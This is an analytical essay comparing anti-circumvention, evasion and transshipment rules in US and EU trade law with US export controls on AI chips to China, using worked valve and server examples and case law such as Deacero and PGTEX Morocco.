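# Anti-circumvention and transshipment rules in trade law as a precedent for AI chip export controls

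## Import duties, export controls and goods sent through a third country

Anti-circumvention rules in trade law address attempts to avoid import duties. When a government puts an extra duty on a product from one country, sellers may alter the product, finish assembling it elsewhere or send it by another route, so that they can sell much the same goods to the same customers without the duty. Trade authorities have dealt with this for decades. The United States now has a related problem with the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). It restricts their sale to China, but a buyer elsewhere can pass the chips on, or keep them in a data centre and rent their computing power to a Chinese company. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed partly at five countries where it considers the risk of such diversion unusually high.

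Import duties and export controls can both be circumvented through an intermediary country, meaning a third country that goods pass through, or where companies assemble or use them, between the first seller and the final user. Trade law is therefore a natural precedent for chip controls, but how good a precedent depends on some large differences, beginning with purpose. A duty lets goods in at a higher price, while an export control is meant to keep certain users from getting them at all.

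### An anti-dumping duty and the detour around it

An anti-dumping duty is an extra import duty on goods that a foreign producer sells abroad below their "normal value", when those sales harm producers in the importing country. Normal value is usually the price in the producer's home market. If that price can't be used, US officials use the price in a third country or calculate normal value from the cost of production. The Department of Commerce's *Dumping Allegation*, a guide for American companies petitioning for a duty, defines the dumping margin as the difference between normal value and the US price, divided by the US price.

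Suppose a factory in country A sells a valve for $130 at home and for $100 to an American importer. The margin is (130 − 100) ÷ 100, or 30 per cent. If the US International Trade Commission, a separate agency, also finds that the imports injure American valve makers, the Commerce Department issues a duty order and the importer owes $30 on every valve from country A. The importer owes no extra duty on valves from country B, which nobody has complained about.

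Suppose the importer can get A's valves into the United States as products of country B. A warehouse in B might relabel the boxes, or a workshop there might do the last few minutes of assembly. If the extra freight and the middleman cost $8 a valve, the importer keeps $22 a valve, or $220,000 on a shipment of 10,000. If the margin were 5 per cent, the same detour would lose $3 a valve. Sending the valves through B's port with accurate papers saves nothing, since the duty depends on where a valve comes from and not on the last port it left. Trade lawyers call movement through an intermediary port or country transshipment, and it is lawful unless someone misstates the origin or destination or lacks a required permit.

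*Economic Research into the Circumvention of Trade Remedies* (2022), a Frontier Economics study for the British trade authority, describes the same incentive as a "wedge" between world prices and protected prices. It arises because these duties apply to particular products and firms, which leaves other routes open at the lower price. The study found that, among anti-circumvention inquiries that ended in duties from 2009 to 2021, China was involved in 29 of the European Union's 32 cases and 22 of the 32 American ones. When a third country was involved, it was most often in Southeast Asia. Vietnam featured in about a third of the American cases and Malaysia in about a third of the European ones.

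Those counts partly reflect where duties are most common and highest. China is the most frequent target of anti-dumping duties, and it usually faces higher ones because authorities treat it as a non-market economy. The Department of Commerce, for example, values Chinese production costs at the prices of a "surrogate" market economy. But Frontier Economics found that China's share of circumvention cases was larger than its share of anti-dumping cases, so the number of duties does not fully explain the counts.

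### Export licences, AI accelerators and the controls on China

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which items need one. It acts mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law covers exports from the United States, reexports (sending an item from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

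How strict a control is depends on whether a shipment needs a licence and how officials review the application. They may start from a presumption of approval, judge each case on its facts, or start from a presumption of denial, which for most applicants is close to a ban. BIS can change either the licence requirement or the review policy without changing the other, and it has made both kinds of change in 2026.

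The chips at issue are AI accelerators, which perform the very large numbers of simultaneous simple calculations needed to train and run AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, whose H100 is a common yardstick for computing power. GPUs provide the speed that supercomputing and AI need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Developers of leading models link thousands of them in data centres. Customers can use these machines remotely, a complication that did not arise with valves.

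The US government's stated reasons for restricting chip sales are mainly military. When the first controls came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China was using such chips and computers for weapons of mass destruction, faster and more accurate military decision-making, and human rights abuses. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation to these concerns.

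The controls also have an economic motive. The Congressional Research Service describes them as an effort to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of rival capabilities. It also records the main objection, that cutting China off pushes it to build its own chips, and the reply that China was already set on technological self-reliance.

The controls have changed every year since they began. In October 2022 BIS first required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. Nvidia responded with modified chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which fell just below the limits. In October 2023 BIS restricted those chips too and extended the controls to more countries to prevent diversion through them. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 43 such countries. The same rule introduced a headquarters test, under which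 a company based in China, or with a parent company there, needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that exempted 18 close partners, limited total computing power for most other countries and presumed denial for China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would abandon the rule and never enforced it, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In January 2026 BIS moved exports of the Nvidia H200, and chips of similar or lesser power, from the United States to users in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The November 2026 rule, in force since the 19th, requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for chips going to data centres anywhere that supply large amounts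 of computing power to Chinese companies.

The January change followed President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The change limits total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and it requires an independent American laboratory to test each batch before it leaves. But the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for reexports to China and for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Direct exports of this class of chip to China are therefore now easier to license than shipments through a third country. In the valve example, by contrast, the direct route costs the importer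 more. For chips above the H200's level, both routes remain closed, and the incentive to ship through a third country is as strong as before.

The November rule had an awkward political birth. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, described a Commerce Department "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling, on the day the president set off to meet Xi Jinping. The department's own account borrows the vocabulary of trade law. Existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), must not be "circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". ("Super intelligence" is this administration's official term for AI.)

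### Enforcement before and after the border

Routing a valve through other countries to avoid a US import duty is only worthwhile if the valve ends up in the United States. It has to arrive at an American port, where customs officers can open the box and an importer has to put a name on the paperwork. The United States therefore enforces the duty at its own border.

The final duty can also be set long after the goods arrive. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Remedies* (2024), the importer pays a cash deposit against the estimated duty on arrival, and customs delays "liquidation", the final settlement of the bill. Once a year, the companies concerned may ask the Commerce Department to review the order and work out what importers actually owe, which may be more or less than the deposit. The same procedure covers countervailing duties, which offset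 a foreign government's subsidy. If the deposit was too low, customs can pursue the importer for the difference, but it does not always collect the money. The Congressional Research Service reports complaints in Congress that customs investigates too slowly and collects too little. In the 2020 fiscal year, customs assessed about $1.8 billion in deposits on $18.2 billion of goods and levied a little over $31 million in penalties for fraud and negligence.

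Unlike goods subject to import duties, chips subject to export controls are usually leaving the United States. BIS makes its decision before they leave, largely on information from the exporter, and any breach happens afterwards in another country's jurisdiction. Some of these chips never cross an American border, because the controls also cover certain chips made abroad. The conditions for selling an H200 to China show how much has to be settled in advance. The laboratory test takes place in the United States, but after that the rule depends on the buyer to screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.

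The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask to inspect a chip's foreign user, but the host government must allow the inspection. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, a foreign company goes onto the "Unverified List" if its government stalls a check for 60 days. After a further 60-day process, the company may go onto the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence for American technology. The threat to future purchases gives companies and governments a reason to cooperate, but it does not retrieve chips that have already gone.

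BIS has not made a practice of recovering chips, even where it has known about a likely breach. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that its headquarters test had stayed in force all along. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence could nevertheless go on using them until further notice. There was some excuse for this leniency, since the half-abandoned Diffusion Rule had left companies unsure which requirements still applied, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The November rule is firmer with data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale, giving them 90 days to obtain a licence, but the threatened penalty is again "future export restrictions".

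Late enforcement also repairs less of the harm from evading a chip control than from evading a duty. If customs collects $30 two years late, the American valve maker has lost some sales, but the government has its money and the importer has lost most of the advantage. Two years of computing cannot be recovered in this way, because any model the chip helped to train already exists. Chip controls therefore have to rely much more on prevention than duties do, though they do not have to be perfect. If the aim is to limit China's total computing power, stopping most of the chips achieves most of the aim.

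### The argument for borrowing from trade law

Trade authorities have tests of origin, certificates, methods for spotting suspicious trade flows, penalties, and measures against whole countries. The argument for borrowing these tools for chip export controls is that they were designed for goods routed through third countries to get around trade rules, and that chip diversion works the same way. This argument rests on five premises, which are examined in turn below.

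1. The routes have the same shape. A chip that a Malaysian company buys and sends on to China has to resemble the relabelled valve closely enough for the same kind of rule to catch both. Rented computing is the hardest fit, because the chip may stay exactly where its paperwork places it.

2. A rule can separate rerouted goods from honest trade. This is difficult even for duties. Frontier Economics notes that a duty may lead a company to move its factory for good economic reasons, which is not circumvention, and that governments have tried and failed to agree on an international definition. A data centre in Malaysia may likewise have a local bank and a Chinese AI developer as customers in the same building.

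3. Authorities can detect breaches and prove them. Customs officers have the goods in front of them and can demand the importer's records. BIS often has only documents from abroad, and sometimes a visit.

4. Penalties can outweigh the gain. Suppose customs catches one rerouted valve in ten and then collects the duty it should have had. The fine on that valve must exceed $190, nearly twice its price, before the detour stops paying on average. The sum for chips depends on how much more a restricted buyer will pay and on how often anyone gets caught.

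5. Intermediary countries will cooperate, or the enforcing country can press them to. An importing country that gets no help from country B can still inspect the valves and charge the duty at its own port. For a chip already in a warehouse in country B, BIS has to rely on that country's government for access, and on threats about future trade if the government refuses.

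## Transshipment, circumvention, evasion and relocation told apart

The first premise, that chips and dutiable goods travel by similar routes, is hard to judge if one word covers all the routes. Before Congress passed the US anti-circumvention law in 1988, a Senate committee complained of "circumvention, diversion, and evasion" together, as Dunn, Shookman and colleagues recount in *Circumvention, Evasion, and Enforcement of Antidumping and Countervailing Orders* (2025). Trade lawyers now distinguish these terms. Evasion means escaping a duty or control through a false statement or an omission. Circumvention means changing a product, its assembly or its route so that it formally falls outside a duty order while the trade stays the same in substance, and a company can do this while filling in every form truthfully.

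The labels have different legal consequences. Evading a duty is illegal, while circumventing one is usually legal and leads the government to extend the duty to the company's goods. If a company escapes a duty in a way that is neither evasion nor circumvention, the government has to accept it or start a new case.

| Practice | Example with goods | Nearest case with chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful transshipment | Tunisian olive oil shipped from Spain and labelled Tunisian | Chips shipped through Singapore to a permitted buyer |
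| False origin | Chinese lifts allegedly sold as Polish | Chips sent on to China under a false description or end user |
| Third-country assembly | Chinese steel coated in the United Arab Emirates | A server built abroad around restricted chips |
| Minor alteration | Steel rod made slightly thinner than the duty order's minimum | Nvidia's A800 and H800 |
| Later-developed product | A new type of small engine | A new generation of chips |
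| Relocation | A factory moved to a country without the duty | A Chinese company's working data centre abroad |

### True papers and false papers

In October 2019 the United States put an extra 25 per cent tariff on 64 Spanish products, including olive oil, in a dispute over aircraft subsidies. Minondo (2023), in *How exporters neutralized an increase in tariffs*, found that Spanish oil companies responded by buying more oil from Tunisia and Portugal, whose olive oil the tariff did not cover. They bottled it in Spain, labelled it with its true origin and shipped it to America. US customs did not consider bottling enough of a change to make the oil Spanish, so the importer owed no extra tariff.

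This was lawful avoidance, but it looked like fraud in the trade figures. Spanish and American customs each recorded the trade correctly under their own rules, yet by the end of the tariff period Spain showed a 14 per cent rise in olive oil exports to the United States, while the United States showed a 53 per cent fall in imports of Spanish olive oil.

Transshipment becomes evasion when the goods' stated origin is false. Zhong Lun's *The Rise of Four New Trade-Remedy Tools*, an article from a Chinese law firm, describes an American case in which a company was accused of assembling Chinese lifting platforms in Poland and passing them off as Polish. US customs investigates such allegations under the Enforce and Protect Act of 2015. By mid-October 2025 it had decided 421 cases under that law, of which 382 involved transshipment, most often through Malaysia.

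Frontier Economics, by contrast, found no American *circumvention* case involving transshipment, probably because US authorities handle false origin as customs fraud. The European Union does count sending goods through a third country as circumvention. It extended its duties on American biodiesel to fuel arriving from Canada after trade data suggested the fuel had actually come from the United States. Official US and EU counts of circumvention therefore measure different things.

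Chip smuggling fits this part of the precedent well. A chip that passes through Singapore to a permitted buyer is as lawful as the Tunisian oil. Someone who describes servers as ordinary computer parts, or names a front company as the end user, is acting much like the seller of a relabelled valve. CSIS classifies such deception as "illicit evasion" and mentions press investigations of smuggled orders worth more than $100 million, some for entire servers.

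With a chip, though, the lie is about who will use it, and nothing in the chip itself shows that. A valve's origin is settled when the factory makes it, and an inspector can look for traces of it in the metal, the packaging or the factory's books.

### Assembly abroad and companies in between

Al Ghurair Iron & Steel, a company in the United Arab Emirates, bought hot-rolled steel from China, coated it against corrosion and exported it to the United States. It admitted where the steel came from, but the Commerce Department found in 2020 that it was circumventing the duty on Chinese coated steel, because the coating added little value compared with the steelmaking in China. Of the 117 circumvention determinations that Dunn and colleagues counted from 1988 to August 2024, 72 per cent likewise concerned finishing or assembly, either in a third country or in the United States itself.

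The obvious chip counterpart is a server built in Malaysia around restricted chips, but it doesn't raise the same difficulty. Nvidia (2023) explained in a notice to investors about the October 2023 rule that the licence requirement also covers any system containing one of the restricted chips. Officials therefore don't have to decide whether the assembly was substantial, as they do with Chinese steel, which can become an Emirati product if enough work is done on it.

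A new company set up abroad to buy the chips has a closer match in a different trade practice. Anti-dumping duties often vary by exporter, so an exporter with a high rate may sell through one with a lower rate. British rules, modelled on the EU's, list this as a form of circumvention. A Chinese group that buys chips through a Malaysian subsidiary likewise changes little more than the name on the order. The headquarters test covers the subsidiary if its ownership is visible. If the group hides the ownership behind a local nominee, this is again evasion.

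### Products redesigned to miss the rule

A seller may change the product instead of the route. The U.S. Code's *Prevention of circumvention of antidumping and countervailing duty orders* (2023) extends a duty order to goods "altered in form or appearance in minor respects". The Commerce Department compares the altered product with the original by physical characteristics, buyers' expectations, use, how companies sell it, and the cost of the alteration relative to the product's value.

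In the leading example, the department issued an order in 2002 putting a duty on steel wire rod from Mexico and five other countries, covering diameters from 5.00 mm up to 19.00 mm. Deacero, a Mexican producer facing a rate of 20.11 per cent, then invested in making 4.75 mm rod and sold it to the United States. The department called this a minor alteration. A lower court disagreed because the order's stated range excluded the thinner rod.

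In *Deacero S.A. de C.V. v. United States* (2016), the Federal Circuit sided with the Commerce Department. It held that an order covering a range of sizes does not expressly exclude every size outside that range, and that reading it that way would make the rule against minor alterations pointless. But under an earlier decision, the department can't extend an order to a product that the order names and excludes, because the US International Trade Commission never examined whether those imports harmed American producers.

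Deacero also made rod thinner than 4.75 mm. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) extended the order to this rod too, and required deposits on shipments going back to February 2018, when it announced the inquiry.

Nvidia did something very similar with the A800 and H800. The October 2022 rule covered chips that met two thresholds, one for computing performance and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes a second. This link speed matters because chips that train a large model together constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia left computing performance above the threshold and cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second for the A800 and 300 for the H800, according to CSIS.

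The A800 looks a lot like the thin rod on the five points. It was for the same kind of customer and the same work. BIS thought such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. But CSET also describes Nvidia as having developed them legally, which is the important difference. A chip that met the letter of the threshold was outside the control, so selling it to China without a licence was not a breach.

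The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to change the rule in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, kept the existing performance threshold and added a limit on performance density, roughly the computing performance per unit of chip area. BIS said the density limit was meant to "preempt future workarounds", and an official quoted by Export Compliance Daily had in mind buyers who combine smaller chips to match a large one. BIS also required companies to notify it before exporting certain chips just below the new thresholds.

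The new controls were due to start on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that they applied immediately to several products, including the A800 and H800 (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023). The government had taken a year to control the first redesigned chips, but Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, later warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

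The two systems treat near misses differently for good reasons. A duty order rests on a finding that particular imports harmed American producers, and a new order needs a new investigation. A flexible rule about minor alterations saves the department from starting again every time a producer makes a rod slightly thinner. BIS, by contrast, can issue a new threshold itself and put it into force within days. Exporters also need to know in advance which chips require a licence because they can face criminal penalties for wilful violations, while an importer who misjudges whether an order covers a rod mostly risks having to pay the duty.

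A clear threshold means that goods sold just below it cannot be recovered later. Deacero's customers had to pay deposits on rod that had already arrived, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not take back A800s that China had bought lawfully. BIS defended its quick introduction of the 2022 controls by arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers, but a year of lawful A800 sales gave them a similar opportunity.

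Legally, the A800 chip is closer to Spanish red wine under the 2019 US tariffs than to steel rod. The tariffs applied to wine of up to 14 per cent alcohol, and Spanish reds usually contain between 13 and 15 per cent, so exporters shifted to the stronger ones. Minondo shows that they changed what they sold and did not just relabel it, because exports of white wine, which is hard to make stronger than 14 per cent, fell much further. The exporters facing these tariffs did not lose a statistically significant amount of US revenue compared with similar Spanish firms. The 1988 law did not apply, because it protects only anti-dumping and countervailing duty orders. Selling stronger wine was therefore lawful avoidance, while selling thinner rod was circumvention, even though the exporters had done much the same thing.

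A separate provision covers products that did not exist when an investigation began. To use it, the Commerce Department must first establish that nobody was selling the product in the United States when the original investigation started. In 2023 it used the provision to extend a duty on Chinese engines of the size used in lawnmowers to a dual-piston version. It had earlier refused to use the provision against Deacero, because thin rod was already on the market before the order. Chip controls handle new products more easily, because a future chip that reaches the performance thresholds needs a licence from its first day on sale, without any inquiry into whether it is new.

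### Moving the factory, moving the data centre

Companies can also escape a duty by actually moving production to another country, and moving again if the duty follows. Trade lawyers call this country hopping. In the case of large washing machines, the United States imposed duties on machines from South Korea and Mexico in 2013, opened a new investigation of China in 2015, and began a "safeguard" case in 2017 to cover the remaining countries. Frontier Economics lists these as successive new cases, not as circumvention. In each anti-dumping case, the government must show dumping and harm again, which it doesn't have to do when it extends an existing order.

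Suppose the valve maker in country A moves to country B purely because of the duty, but casts, machines and tests its valves there. In the United States this is not circumvention. The statutory factors concern investment, research, production and value added, and substantial manufacturing does not count as minor assembly, whatever the company's motive. British and EU authorities must consider whether a practice has an adequate economic justification apart from avoiding the duty, but their assembly rules also depend on where the parts come from and how much work the company does locally.

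Running a real factory does not always protect a company from a finding of circumvention, however. Al Ghurair argued that its operations in the Emirates were significant, but the US Court of International Trade ruled against it and said that even an "extensive operation" may be minor compared with the whole process of making the product. In 2023 the Commerce Department went further and changed its usual method of comparison to deal with solar factories in Southeast Asia.

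Governments have not agreed on an international definition of circumvention, partly because they disagree about where this line should be. Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have argued at the World Trade Organization that circumvention should cover only fraud, such as false labels, and that anything else should need a new anti-dumping case. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, four of the five countries in the November 2026 chip rule, belong to ASEAN. They had long objected to the broader American idea of circumvention before anyone applied it to data centres.

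The valve factory can be compared with a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, which has engineers, a power contract and paying customers. The data centre may be there as much for cheap land as for chips. None of this matters under the headquarters test, so supplying the company with restricted chips without a licence is a breach.

The answers differ because the valve duty responds to the price of goods made in A. A factory in B has B's costs, and nobody has yet shown that it is dumping. The chip control targets the user, who still uses the machines after moving them. A large investment is evidence in the valve maker's favour, but for BIS a large data centre means more computing power for a company it wants to restrict.

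### A server resold by honest companies

The hardest cases for export law are those in which nobody lies. For example, an American company might sell servers to a dealer in Malaysia, who resells them to a local computing firm, which sells them to another company nearby. Each seller describes the goods correctly and passes on everything it knows. The last buyer belongs to a Chinese group, but nobody asked who owned it.

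If these were valves, trade law would find neither circumvention nor evasion. They would still be products of country A after any number of resales, the last honest seller would say so, and the importer would pay the $30.

The rules for reselling chips depend on whether the chips arrived under a licence. If they did, each later transfer within the country also needs authorisation, unless the original licence already allows it. The Bureau of Industry and Security reads "transfer" so broadly that sending a machine to a repair shop, a warehouse or a scrap dealer can count as a change of end user. An honest dealer can therefore breach the rules by reselling to an acceptable local firm. If the chips arrived without needing a licence, the local resale may be allowed, but the final sale to the Chinese-owned company still needed one.

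Companies further up the chain are much harder to fault. Some BIS rules on end use apply only to a seller with "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. In its supercomputer rules, BIS expects sellers to weigh the information they receive in the normal course of business, but not to collect a statement from every computer user in China. The American company may have done everything the rules required even though a restricted buyer now has the servers. The November 2026 rule requires licences for Malaysia and four other countries, which should put more of these resales under conditions set in advance.

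### How far the routes match

The first premise holds best for false documents. A smuggler who names a false end user and an importer who names a false origin both need an official to believe a document, so methods for testing documents are useful in both fields. The premise also accurately describes what companies do when they redesign chips, but BIS would need a new kind of rule to cover chips that fall just outside its controls.

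The analogy between trade law and chip export controls does not hold for assembly or relocation. These matter in trade law because enough work in another country can give goods a new origin and take them outside the duty. But work done in Malaysia does not change whether a chip's buyer is Chinese. This limits how much BIS can borrow from trade law, since almost three-quarters of American circumvention determinations are about assembly. The customs-fraud cases are a better guide to the routes that chips take than the anti-circumvention cases.

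Neither body of cases offers a match for rented computing, since a valve has to reach the customer before it is any use.

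## When assembly in a third country counts as circumvention

Most American circumvention cases concern assembly or finishing. They are difficult because an anti-dumping duty applies to goods from a named country, and a product made with parts from country A and labour from country B could be said to come from either. Customs authorities normally decide origin with the substantial transformation test, which assigns a product to the last country where processing turned it into a different article. To apply it, American courts look for a new name, character or use. A valve made in A and relabelled in B still comes from A. If a foundry in B casts a valve from A's scrap metal, the valve comes from B.

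The test leaves a gap between those two cases because it depends only on whether the product changed in kind, while a detour is attractive when the change costs little. A valve body, a stem and a seal are arguably different articles from a working valve, so a workshop that fits them together may give the valve a new origin for a few dollars. Duty orders widen the gap because they describe products narrowly. Puccio and Erbahar (2016), in *Circumvention of Anti-dumping*, point out that a company can escape a duty by transforming a product just enough to fall outside the description. Governments could tighten the origin test, but they also use it for ordinary tariffs and for labels, so tightening it for one duty would disrupt those too.

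Anti-circumvention law can instead extend a duty to goods whatever their declared origin. PGTEX Morocco, a subsidiary of a Chinese group, knitted Chinese glass-fibre rovings (bundles of filament) into fabric for uses such as wind-turbine blades. Although the company had certificates of Moroccan origin for the fabric, the European Commission extended the 30.7 per cent countervailing duty on Chinese fabric to fabric from Morocco, "whether declared as originating in Morocco or not". *Duties on Morocco glass-fiber fabrics legally sound, EU court says* (Sopinska, 2024) reports that the company challenged the extension in the EU General Court and lost (*PGTEX Morocco v Commission*, 2024).

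### Section 781 and the "minor or insignificant" process

The American rule is section 781 of the Tariff Act of 1930, in Title 19 of the U.S. Code. It lets the Commerce Department extend a duty order in four situations: when a company assembles the goods in the United States from imported parts, assembles or completes them in another foreign country, makes minor alterations to them, or sells a product developed after the original investigation began. The thin steel rod was a case of minor alteration, and the dual-piston engine was a later-developed product.

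For assembly in another foreign country, the department has to find five things. In the valve example they are:

1. The valve arriving from B is of the same class or kind as the valves under the order on A.
2. Before importation, someone completed or assembled it in B from goods that the order covers or that A produced.
3. The process in B was "minor or insignificant".
4. The goods from A make up a significant portion of the valve's total value.
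5. Action is appropriate to prevent "evasion" of the order. (Congress used the word loosely here, and no false statement is necessary.)

Most of the arguments open to a foreign factory concern the third element. The department must consider the level of investment in B, the research and development there, the nature of the production process, the extent of the production facilities, and whether the processing accounts for a small proportion of the imported valve's value. Congress set no threshold for any of these factors and did not rank them. In a preliminary finding on Vietnamese steel pipe, which CustomsMobile (2022) reproduces, the department relied on "the totality of the factors" to conclude that turning Chinese hot-rolled steel into pipe was minor or insignificant. The finding applied to every Vietnamese producer and exporter.

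The 1988 law was simpler. Assembly within the United States counted as circumvention only if the difference in value between the finished goods and the imported parts was "small", according to an American submission in GATT's *EEC* (1990), a panel report under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Congress introduced the "minor or insignificant" test in 1994. A company can no longer calculate in advance how much work will be enough, which makes the rule harder to game but also harder for an honest investor to plan around.

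Even when all five elements are present, the department "may" extend the order but does not have to. It must also consider the pattern of trade, any affiliation between the maker of the parts and the assembler, and whether shipments of parts to B have risen since the original investigation began. These facts can suggest a motive, but the department does not have to prove that the company moved to avoid the duty.

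The US International Trade Commission, whose finding of injury supports the original order, provides another check. The Commerce Department must notify the commission before extending an order to goods assembled in another country. If the commission sees a significant injury problem, it can give written advice within 60 days on whether the extension would contradict its earlier finding. In a case about Chinese refrigerant blends, the department tried to bring their components under the order, but Zhong Lun reports that it backed down after the commission objected that it had already found no injury from the components. Congress told the department to finish circumvention inquiries within 300 days where practicable.

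### Article 13 and the question of motive

The European Union's rule, Article 13 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/1036* (2016), relies more on motive and arithmetic. The European Commission must first find a change in the pattern of trade, such as falling imports of valves from country A and rising imports from country B. It must then find that the change stems from a practice with "insufficient due cause or economic justification" other than the duty. It also needs evidence that the new imports injure EU producers or undermine the duty through their prices or quantities, and evidence of dumping measured against the normal value from the original case.

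Crochet and Zhou (2023), in a critical study of the European rules, set out the conditions specific to assembly. The operation must have started or substantially increased since the original investigation opened, or just before. Parts from the country under the duty must make up at least 60 per cent of the value of all the parts. Even then, the Commission cannot find circumvention if the operation adds value of more than 25 per cent of the manufacturing cost.

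EU courts have made it easier for the Commission to establish motive. If a factory opens at about the time of an investigation, they let the Commission presume that its purpose is to avoid the duty, and the company has to prove that it had other reasonable grounds. PGTEX Morocco said that its factory was part of a long-planned expansion and would supply an important local customer. The EU General Court was not persuaded. The group had set the company up in October 2019, five months after the EU opened its anti-subsidy investigation. All the company's exports in 2020 went to the EU, and it sold only a small fraction of its output in Morocco. In its annual report, the Chinese parent had also described the plant both as part of a wider business strategy and as a way to "actively respond" to the EU's anti-dumping investigation.

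### A valve and a server under the European numbers

Suppose a workshop in B buys all its valve parts from A, which puts it above the 60 per cent threshold. The parts cost $80 a valve, and labour, energy and machinery add $20. The value added is therefore 20 per cent of the $100 manufacturing cost, too little for the exemption. If the Commission also establishes the change in trade and the other conditions, it can extend the duty on valves from A to valves from B.

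Suppose instead that the workshop buys rough castings from A and machines them itself. The parts cost $73 and the work adds $27, which is 27 per cent of the total. The valve therefore qualifies for the exemption, even if every casting still comes from A and the owner moved to B purely because of the duty.

If P is the cost of the parts and V is the value added, the exemption applies when V ÷ (P + V) is greater than 0.25, or equivalently when V is more than a third of P. A workshop with $80 of parts must therefore add more than $26.67 of value to qualify. Alternatively, it can buy more than 40 per cent of its parts, by value, outside A, which brings the share from A below the 60 per cent threshold.

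The test gives a very different result for a server with eight AI accelerators. In round, illustrative figures, each accelerator costs $25,000, the processors, memory, casing and other parts cost $50,000 in total, and assembly and testing cost $10,000. The accelerators are treated as parts from the country under the duty.

| | Valve, simple assembly | Valve, with machining | Server with eight accelerators |
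|---|---|---|---|
| Parts from the country under the duty | $80 | $73 | $200,000 |
| Other parts | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Value added | $20 | $27 | $10,000 |
| Manufacturing cost | $100 | $100 | $260,000 |
| Share of parts (threshold 60%) | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Value added as a share of cost (exempt above 25%) | 20% | 27% | 3.8% |
| Exempt? | No | Yes | No |

The assembler would have to add more than $83,333 of value to reach the exemption. Even if it made all the other parts itself and counted their full value as its own work, it would add only $60,000 out of $260,000, or 23 per cent, because the accelerators cost so much more than everything else. American export rules produce the same result without a value calculation, since they cover any server containing a restricted chip.

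But the European numbers would be a poor guide to data centres. If the building, power supply and cooling added another $100,000 per server, local value would come to $110,000 out of $360,000, or 31 per cent, and the operation would pass, although the chips would do the same computing for the same customer.

### What counts as value, and as assembly

Whether a company passes the 25 per cent test depends on which costs the Commission accepts. PGTEX Morocco calculated that it had added enough value. Its two main costs were depreciation and rent, and it had counted depreciation as if its machines had run for 300 days in 2020. The Commission pointed out that four of the machines had left Shanghai only in November 2019, and that the company had first reported starting production in April 2020. The Commission reduced the depreciation and rent to reflect how little of its capacity the plant had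 used, and left out the rent on a second building where no machines were yet running. These changes brought the value added below 25 per cent. The court accepted this method because an idle machine adds no value to the parts, even though it costs money.

The same adjustment could push the valve with $27 of value added below the 25 per cent threshold. If $12 of the $27 is depreciation and rent, and the machines run at half capacity, the Commission would count only $6 of that expense. The value added would fall to $21, which is 21 or 22 per cent of the cost, depending on whether the idle expense is also subtracted from the total. New factories seldom run at full capacity in their first year, and the timing condition leads the Commission to look at new factories. A genuine manufacturer that has just opened is therefore at more risk than one would expect from the 25 per cent rule.

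PGTEX Morocco also argued that its knitting process was too complex to be mere assembly. The court found complexity irrelevant because the rule depended on the share of parts and the value added. It treated "completion" as a category of assembly, so even making a new product with specialised machinery could count.

The same court, the EU General Court, took a narrower view in *Çolakoğlu Metalurji/Comisión* (4 March 2026). Çolakoğlu, a Turkish steelmaker, had bought stainless-steel slabs from Indonesia and rolled them into sheets and coils. The Commission had extended a duty on Indonesian steel to these products, at a rate of 17.3 per cent (SteelOrbis, *EU General Court annuls extension of AD on Turkish stainless steel*). The judges annulled the extension. According to *Anti-dumping and anti-circumvention* (2026), a summary by the French law firm Fidal, the court held that assembly requires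 a company to combine several parts, which rolling a slab does not involve.

The two results may be compatible, since fabric joins many strands and a rolled slab is still one piece of steel, but the reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Commission has appealed, arguing that completion can include processing a single input, as MLex's *EU Commission's appeal against Çolakoğlu Metalurji court win published* (2026) reports. India avoided this dispute with a broader rule. According to Mondaq's *Redefining ‘Assembly Operations’*, the rule expressly covers assembly, finishing and completion, so the same rolling operation could still be circumvention there.

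### Japanese typewriters and the 1990 panel

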